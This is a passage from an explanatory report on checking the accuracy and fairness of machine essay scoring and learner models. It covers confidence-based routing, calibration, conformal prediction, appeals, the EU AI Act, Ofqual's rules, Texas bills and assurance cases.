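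Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If a rater's errors have a variance of 0.5 and the engine's have a variance of 0.3, the average of the two marks has an error variance of (0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.2. But averaging cannot remove a bias that the rater and the engine share, and a shared bias will not make their marks differ enough to trigger a check. Marking everything twice also gives up much of the money and time that machine scoring saves.

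Suppose an agency has 100,000 machine-scored essays, of which 10,000 have the wrong score, and enough staff to re-mark 25,000. A random sample of that size would contain about 2,500 of the errors. If 60% of the errors are in the 25,000 essays with the lowest confidence ratings from the engine, re-marking those essays instead would catch 6,000. The other 4,000 would remain among the 75,000 essays that staff did not re-mark.

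These figures hold only if the people who re-mark are always right. If they also get 10% of essays wrong, re-marking a random sample replaces, on average, 2,500 machine errors with 2,500 human ones. Re-marking the quarter of essays that the machine scored with the least confidence still helps, since it replaces 6,000 errors with 2,500. But those essays are probably harder for people too. If people get 20% of them wrong, 5,000 errors remain in that quarter and the total falls only from 10,000 to 9,000.

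A random sample is still needed to estimate how many errors there are. If people carefully reread a random 1,000 of the 75,000 unrouted essays, they should find about 53 errors. That would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3,000 to 5,000 errors among all 75,000. Texas combines the two approaches by sending people a random tenth of answers, the engine's least confident tenth and answers with unusual features.

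Karjus and colleagues suggest two similar designs for Estonia. In one, a machine replaces one of the two raters and a person settles large disagreements. In the other, the machine scores everything first, and people concentrate on borderline answers and those with conflicting scores.

### Calibration

Confidence values are calibrated if they match how often the engine is right. Of the essays that it scores with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should have the right score. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts essays into groups by confidence:

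ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of essays in group b and N is the total. Suppose an engine's average confidence is 90% on a group of 600 essays, and it scores 80% of them correctly. On another group of 400, its average confidence is 60% and it scores 55% correctly. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Wilkens and colleagues found that confidence values had an error of 0.08 for three of their French models and 0.15 for the most accurate one. An agency that chose the model with the best agreement would therefore have got the least trustworthy confidence values. Human raters had an error of 0.19, but this comparison is weaker because raters give a level, not a probability.

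An engine's confidence values can be well calibrated and still not show which essays need human review. If an engine assigns 90% confidence to every essay and scores 90% of them correctly, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values cannot identify the other 10%. An agency that sends the least confident quarter of essays to people needs values that accurately rank essays by how likely their scores are to be right. The values must also be calibrated if the agency wants to release only scores that are at least 95% likely to be right.

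Texas ranks machine scores by confidence and sends the least confident tenth to human reviewers. This keeps the workload predictable but does not keep the error rate steady. In a year with an unusually difficult question, that tenth might contain a much smaller share of the errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the engine's past errors to set a cut-off, without assuming that the engine's confidence values are calibrated. An agency that wants its predicted score ranges to include the human score 90% of the time would take these steps.

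1. It collects 999 human-scored essays that the engine did not train on.
2. For each essay, it subtracts the probability that the engine gave to the human score from 1. A large result means that the human score surprised the engine.
3. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose this is 0.75.
4. For each new essay, it lists every score to which the engine gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
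5. It releases the engine's score if the list contains exactly one score, and otherwise sends the essay to a person.

In Ana's earlier example, the engine gave her language conventions mark a 39% chance of being a 2, a 33% chance of being a 3, and less than 25% for each other mark. Her list contains two scores, so a person would mark the essay. If the engine had given 85% to one score, the agency would have released that score.

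The method ensures that, on average, at least 90% of the lists contain the score a human rater would give, provided the new essays resemble the 999. It does not ensure that 90% of the released scores are right. Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 essays have a single score on their list, and 10,000 lists miss the human score. If all the misses were among the single-score lists, one in six released scores would be wrong. The guarantee also may not hold for each group of students, so the agency should check the released scores directly, by group.

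Researchers are also trying other ways to measure a language model's uncertainty. *An Artificial Intelligence‐Enhanced Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents write reasons for a score, identify levels of uncertainty and then assign the final score. The study used chemistry answers from 834 middle school students.

### Confident errors

Every form of routing misses errors that the engine makes with high confidence. An engine that has learned to treat bad spelling as a sign of weak writing may, with high confidence, give a low score to a well-argued essay by a student with dyslexia. A technical fault that loses or misdirects a score after the engine has produced it would not affect the confidence value either. Such a fault is one possible explanation for the Massachusetts errors.

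The French results give some support to routing, because the models tended to misplace the same essays that human raters disagreed about. Raters agreed with one another 78% of the time on essays that all four tested models placed correctly, and 63% of the time on essays that all four placed incorrectly. But models can agree on a wrong score, so running several of them would not necessarily expose the error. Random checks, experiments with altered answers and reviews of very large gaps between human and machine scores can find errors that confidence values miss.

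### Changes after launch

An engine that passed every test can become less accurate when the questions change. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which QWK was 0.225 lower when engines had not been trained on the question they were scoring. A drop of that size would lower an engine's QWK from 0.85 to about 0.63, below the usual threshold. The French agency constantly renews its questions, so it needs new human scores to check whether the engine still scores accurately.

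The students can change too. McCaffrey and colleagues warn against assuming that results from unmotivated students in a field test will hold in a real exam. For all eight essay questions in the spring 2024 Texas exams, the first version of the engine was trained on a field test from two years earlier, so the state has good reason to retrain it on live answers, as it does.

A new version of a language model can change the scores even when the questions and students stay the same. On the Estonian grade 9 essays, GPT-4.1's total scores averaged 1.25 points higher than GPT-4o's, on a 27-point scale. If an agency had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 between two exam years, the average score would have risen by that much even if the writing had not improved.

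To prevent this, an agency can keep using one version and test any proposed replacement by having it score a fixed set of essays first. If the score changes typically vary by three points from essay to essay, a set of 500 would let the agency measure the average shift to within about a quarter of a point.

During an exam, staff can watch for unusual numbers of high, low or unscorable answers. Texas monitors its engine and its human scorers daily. If average scores fall, the engine may have become harsher or the students may have written worse essays, and only careful human marking can show which. Human raters' standards also drift as they gain experience. An engine that always gives the same answer the same score can help detect this drift, which is one advantage of older engines over language models.

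### What appeals can show

Appeals reveal scoring errors with little extra work, but they cover very few students. In Estonia, where people marked the upper secondary essays, appeals raised the scores of about 35 essays in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Roughly 400 essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 650 in 2024. Double marking therefore revealed about 11 times as many doubtful scores as appeals corrected.

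As with the Texas rescoring requests, the success rate of appeals is not an error rate. Appeals are more useful for finding patterns. If an agency records the question, the engine's confidence and the old and new scores for each appeal, it may notice that one question or type of keyboard accounts for many of the corrections. It can then reread similar answers from students who did not appeal. It should count scores that were too high as well as those that were too low, even if it has promised never to lower a student's mark.

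### Answers that suggest a student is in danger

Students sometimes write about suicide, abuse or plans to hurt someone in an exam answer. A human scorer can report this, but if a machine scores the answer, it may go unread. An overview from NCME (2025) mentions scoring software that includes an engine for detecting disturbing content.

These alerts need different standards from scoring. Suppose 100 of a million answers need urgent attention, and the detector catches 95 of them but also flags 2,000 harmless ones, such as violent stories. Fewer than one in 20 alerts would be real. That would be too many false alarms for a scoring engine, but people can read 2,095 answers quickly, and a missed warning could lead to a death. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

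Random sampling does not work well either. With five missed answers among nearly a million, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. An agency would have to test the detector on alarming answers from past exams and on examples written by specialists.

The detector also has to check answers that the scoring engine sets aside. In Texas, an essay of fewer than nine words gets a zero without going to a human scorer, and a plea for help can be shorter than that. Scores can take weeks, but alerts must go out within hours to someone who can contact the student.

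### Checks for learner models

Nobody can re-mark what a student knows, but a school can check a learner model by comparing its predictions with students' later answers. In the earlier example of finding a slope, the Bayesian knowledge tracing model estimated a 95% probability that Ana knew the skill and about an 86% chance that she would get the next question right. If only 70% of students with the same estimate answer a new question correctly a week later, the model's estimate was too high or the students have forgotten some of what they learned. In either case, the school should not take the 95% to mean lasting mastery.

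A school or software company could give a short separate test to a random sample of students whom the software has moved ahead. It should also test some whom the software has held back, to find any who were ready sooner. Uncertain cases are simpler to handle than in essay scoring, because the software can give the student another question whenever an estimate is close to the cut-off. Teachers' decisions to overrule the software can serve as appeals if the company records them and checks how the students did afterwards. After retraining a model, the company can run the old and new versions on the same records and count how many students would get a different decision.

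The thresholds for essay scoring do not apply to learner models, because they rest on agreement with human raters. Learner models have no comparably accepted minimum AUC, and the common 95% cut-off for mastery applies to the model's own estimate without measuring its accuracy. There is also no settled standard for how long after practice to test students, or for what share of them the software may wrongly move on to new material. Software that only chooses practice questions may not need such standards, because a bad choice does little harm. A school that used the same estimates to place students in courses would have to set its own limits and check them against a separate test.

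## Laws, regulators and assurance cases

Testing organisations and software companies have mostly chosen their own checks. In the European Union, a law will require evidence about many AI systems used in education from December 2027. England's exam regulator already forbids using AI as the only marker, and some Texas legislators want to ban machine scoring altogether. None of these rules or proposals sets an acceptable level of error, so an exam agency still has to argue that its system is good enough. An assurance case is one way to set out that argument.

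### Four high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or which institution a person attends
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the results steer their further learning
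- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students during tests to detect prohibited behaviour

The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American company that scored an Estonian exam would have to comply, but the Act does not affect Ana's exam in Texas.

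A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Under the Act, four kinds of task can qualify: narrow procedural work, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparing for an assessment. Software that only turns scanned handwriting into text might qualify as narrow procedural work. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

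The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or performance at work.

### An essay engine and a practice app

If an EU country used an engine like the Texas one in its graduation exam, the engine would be high-risk because it would evaluate what students had learned and help to decide who graduates. Having a person confirm each mark would probably not change this. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific evaluation does more than preparatory work. A tool that only checked finished human marks for odd patterns, and sent the affected essays to another person, would be more likely to qualify for the exemption.

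Ana's algebra software would probably be high-risk too, because it evaluates her learning and uses the result to guide what she learns next. Its learner model almost certainly profiles her, which would rule out the exemption. The Act would therefore put software that chooses practice questions in the same class as software that awards graduation marks, although their errors have very different consequences. The Act refers to learning in educational institutions, so it may not cover an app that a parent buys for home use in this category.

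Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A practice app that used a webcam to tell whether Ana was frustrated would be illegal. The Commission reads the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so a detector that used only her answers and hint requests would probably be legal.

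### What the high-risk duties require

The table gives examples of what the main duties might mean for each system.

| Duty | Essay engine | Practice app |
|---|---|---|
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Train and test on essays from the kinds of students who take the exam | Include pupils from the kinds of schools that will use the app |
| Keep automatic records | Log the engine version, mark and confidence value for each essay | Log each estimate and the exercise that followed |
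| Allow effective human oversight | Let trained staff overrule a mark | Let teachers see and change the software's choices |
| Be accurate and robust enough for the purpose | Report errors and test for hidden instructions | Compare estimates with later test results |

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Two companies could therefore choose very different thresholds and both believe they comply.

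The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 26* requires schools and exam bodies to follow the company's instructions, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* adds that they must assign oversight to competent people. Competence may not be enough, since the Greek teachers who were most confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

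Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as students' ethnicity or disabilities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, allows companies to process such data for this purpose when no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it after correcting the bias. This removes one legal obstacle to audits, but a company still cannot compare groups if schools never recorded which students belonged to each.

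### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the July 2026 amendment moved the date for educational systems to 2 December 2027.

The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, and schools can go on buying the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which should cover a state exam agency's scoring engine. An unchanged app sold only to private schools might never have to comply.

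It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble describes a significant change as one that the company's original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An engine released before the deadline may have had no such assessment.

The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal duty, so without standards each company must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also late. The Act required them by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's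 *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### England's rule on AI markers

In September 2023 Ofqual told the about 240 organisations that award regulated qualifications in England that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. The rule is binding because these organisations must follow Ofqual's conditions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rule also applies when a school or college marks work for a qualification. It does not cover ordinary homework.

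Ofqual (2024) gave two kinds of reason against leaving marking to machines alone. Its conditions require human judgement in marking and define an assessor as a person. It also thought that bias, errors and unexplained marks could make results unfair. Better technology might resolve the second concern, but using even a perfectly accurate machine as the only marker would still break the conditions unless Ofqual changed them.

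Ofqual has kept this position. Its *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, though promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual wants separate evidence for each setting, because marking mathematics differs from marking English. In July it updated its policy paper to emphasise innovation more, but a notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* confirms that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

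Ofqual also worries about appeals. Students can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, but this is harder if nobody can give a reliable reason for it.

The industry's main reply is that human markers are inconsistent too. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that the test should be whether AI makes assessment more accurate and fairer. This is a reasonable standard for accuracy but does not address the concern about appeals. The association, whose members include technology companies, cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. That figure means little unless we know the type of question, because high agreement is easy to reach when most answers deserve the same mark.

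A ban on using a machine as the sole marker can also be met with token human involvement. Someone could approve 200 machine marks an hour and still formally be the assessor. An opinion article in FE News warns that a reviewer added at the end of the process can give false assurance.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* guidance, last updated in January 2026, sets product safety standards for schools in England. Its headings include filtering, privacy, testing, manipulation and pupils' cognitive development, but none concerns the accuracy of marks. The standards are advisory. They cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to a learner model or scoring engine that produces only numbers.

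### Bills in Texas

Texas legislators proposed three remedies in 2025. The simplest, Representative Garcia Hernandez's *H.B. No. 148*, would have banned the state from using artificial intelligence to score written answers, starting in the 2026–27 school year. The bill did not define artificial intelligence, so state officials, who deny that their scoring engine is AI like ChatGPT, might have argued that the ban did not apply to it.

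Representative Hinojosa's bill, *H.B. No. 5282*, avoided that problem by naming automated scoring engines. It would have allowed an engine only if its training data included answers from disadvantaged students, students learning English and students in special education. An independent body would also have had to certify that the engine was valid and reliable and showed no "measurable bias" against those students.

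The last condition could reward poor testing, because a small audit may miss a large gap, while a very large audit can detect a trivial one. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap and require an audit big enough to detect it.

*H.B. No. 4390* (Davis, 2025) proposed telling parents when a machine had scored their child's answer and letting them have a person rescore it for free if the student failed. This would have removed the $50 risk, but parents would still have had to know about the right to a rescore and ask for it in writing.

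The proposed ban died on 3 September 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). Texas was still scoring most written answers by machine in spring 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Force |
|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions in education | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Law, but educational systems have until December 2027 or later |
| European Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Advice, in draft |
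| Ofqual's rule against AI as sole marker | Binding on organisations that award regulated qualifications |
| Department for Education product standards | Advice |
| Texas bills of 2025 | Proposals; the outright ban died in committee or on the calendar |

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets a stated goal in a stated setting. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for oil platforms and nuclear plants. A company could use an assurance case to organise the evidence that the EU's AI Act requires, although the Act does not require the assurance case itself.

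A case has five parts:

- The goal is the main claim, such as "this engine is fair enough for this exam".
- The context states what the system is, who will use it, and for what decisions.
- The strategy explains how the author has divided the goal into smaller claims.
- The claims are statements that evidence could support or disprove.
- The evidence consists of test results, audits, records and other material for each claim.

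An assurance case resembles the validity argument that testing organisations use, but it can also cover technical faults, security and whether anyone corrects mistakes in time.

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, a website for building assurance cases, includes a teaching example called *Explainable Student Learning Assessment System*. It describes the Oakwood Multi-Academy Trust, a group of 15 secondary schools with about 20,000 students. The trust's software uses Bayesian knowledge tracing with deep learning additions to estimate what each student knows and recommend activities. The goal is for its explanations to help students, teachers and parents understand a student's progress and take suitable action.

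The example suggests four strategies: adapt the explanation to each audience, link it to a next step, describe gaps without labelling the student, and make uncertainty clear. For instance, the software might recommend revising factorisation first, rather than telling a teacher that a student has a 0.3 probability of mastering quadratic equations. The example includes discussion questions and methods for gathering evidence, but learners build the case themselves.

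A case with this goal could succeed even if the software's estimates were poor, because the goal concerns explanations. The estimates may be poor because the software has little data on each student. It analyses about 50,000 interactions a week, or 2.5 per student, which is roughly 100 per student in a school year, and it tracks more than 2,500 concepts. Even a student who studied only a fifth of those concepts in a year would average one interaction for every five concepts studied. Most estimates would therefore depend on starting values or on links between concepts. The advice to revise factorisation would be clear and practical, but the software might have no record of the student ever trying it. A good case would need a separate claim that the estimates are accurate.

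### A short case for an essay engine

Suppose a state wants to show that its engine is fair enough to use in a graduation exam.

**Goal.** The engine's marks are fair enough to count towards deciding whether a student passes the English exam needed to graduate.

**Context.** The case covers this year's questions and students. The essay is one part of the exam, people re-mark some of the essays, and students who fail can retake the exam. "Fair enough" means that the engine causes no more wrong results than ordinary human marking, that among students who deserve to pass, the failure rate differs by at most two percentage points between any two groups, and that the state corrects wrong fails before students lose a place or a diploma. These limits are examples, and choosing them is a political as well as a technical decision.

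**Strategy.** The argument follows an essay from its mark to the student's result, and then to any correction.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engine causes no more wrong passes and fails than ordinary human marking | Agreement with human marks | How many errors fall near the pass mark |
| 2. The chance of a wrong fail is similar across groups | Average gaps between machine and human marks | Error rates among students who deserve to pass |
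| 3. The human marks are not themselves biased against a group (**weakest evidence**) | Training of raters, and agreement between them | Any bias that the raters share |
| 4. Irrelevant features and tricks rarely change the result | Experiments with altered essays | Tricks that nobody has tested |
| 5. The state corrects wrong fails in time | Random checks and appeals | Students who never appeal, and late corrections |

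The state could strengthen the first two claims fairly easily by having a careful panel mark a sample of essays, then comparing each student's exam result under the panel's mark and the engine's. If 4% of students who deserve to pass fail in one group and 6% in another, the state would need about 1,900 such students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The third claim is the weakest because that comparison treats the panel's marks as correct, so it cannot reveal a bias that the panel shares with the raters and the engine. If the bias is against a dialect, hiding students' names would not help much, because the dialect is visible in the writing. Coursework grades have the same weakness if the teachers share the bias.

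The state could ask raters to mark two versions of the same essay, one with the dialect features and one without, after other readers had confirmed that the content was the same. This would test for only one kind of bias. Having people reread every failing essay would support the fifth claim but not the third, because those readers could share the bias.

An honest author might therefore narrow the goal to "the engine adds little unfairness beyond that of human marking". The evidence could support that claim, which may be enough for a state choosing between machine and human scoring. But it would not show that the exam itself is a fair basis for withholding a diploma.

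### Objections to assurance cases

Critics worry that an assurance case can become paperwork that nobody examines, as has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe.

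Defenders reply that a written case at least gives outsiders specific claims to attack. This works only if the agency publishes the case and someone with the right expertise has the time and money to challenge it. In the Texas lawsuit, the court heard little technical criticism of the engine because the school districts called no testing experts. A regulator could pay an independent team to look for evidence against each claim.

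A second worry is that the evidence often comes from the company selling the system, as it did in Texas. The EU's rules will do little to change this, because most companies will assess their own educational systems. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

Hinojosa's bill would have required independent certification, but a certifier that depends on the company for its fees also has a reason to be lenient. An agency can avoid much of this problem by keeping its own set of newly written essays, marked by a panel, and running the engine on them, which it can do without seeing the engine's code. The company cannot train the engine on essays it has never seen, but if it could keep copies, the agency would have to replace the essays after each test.

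Small companies may struggle to pay for all this. If three people read each of the 3,800 essays in the comparison of two groups, at $5 a reading, the marking alone would cost $57,000. That is about 0.1% of New Jersey's $58.7 million testing contract, but a large expense for a company with five staff.

The July 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies in the EU use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest. This reduces paperwork, but a wrong mark does a student the same harm whatever the company's size, so it makes more sense to match the evidence to the stakes. A company whose app only chooses practice questions could write a short assurance case and run a test with a few hundred pupils, while one that wants to score a graduation exam would need the full comparison. The exam agency could pay for one set of panel-marked essays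 and test every bidder's engine on it, so that small companies would not each have to buy their own.
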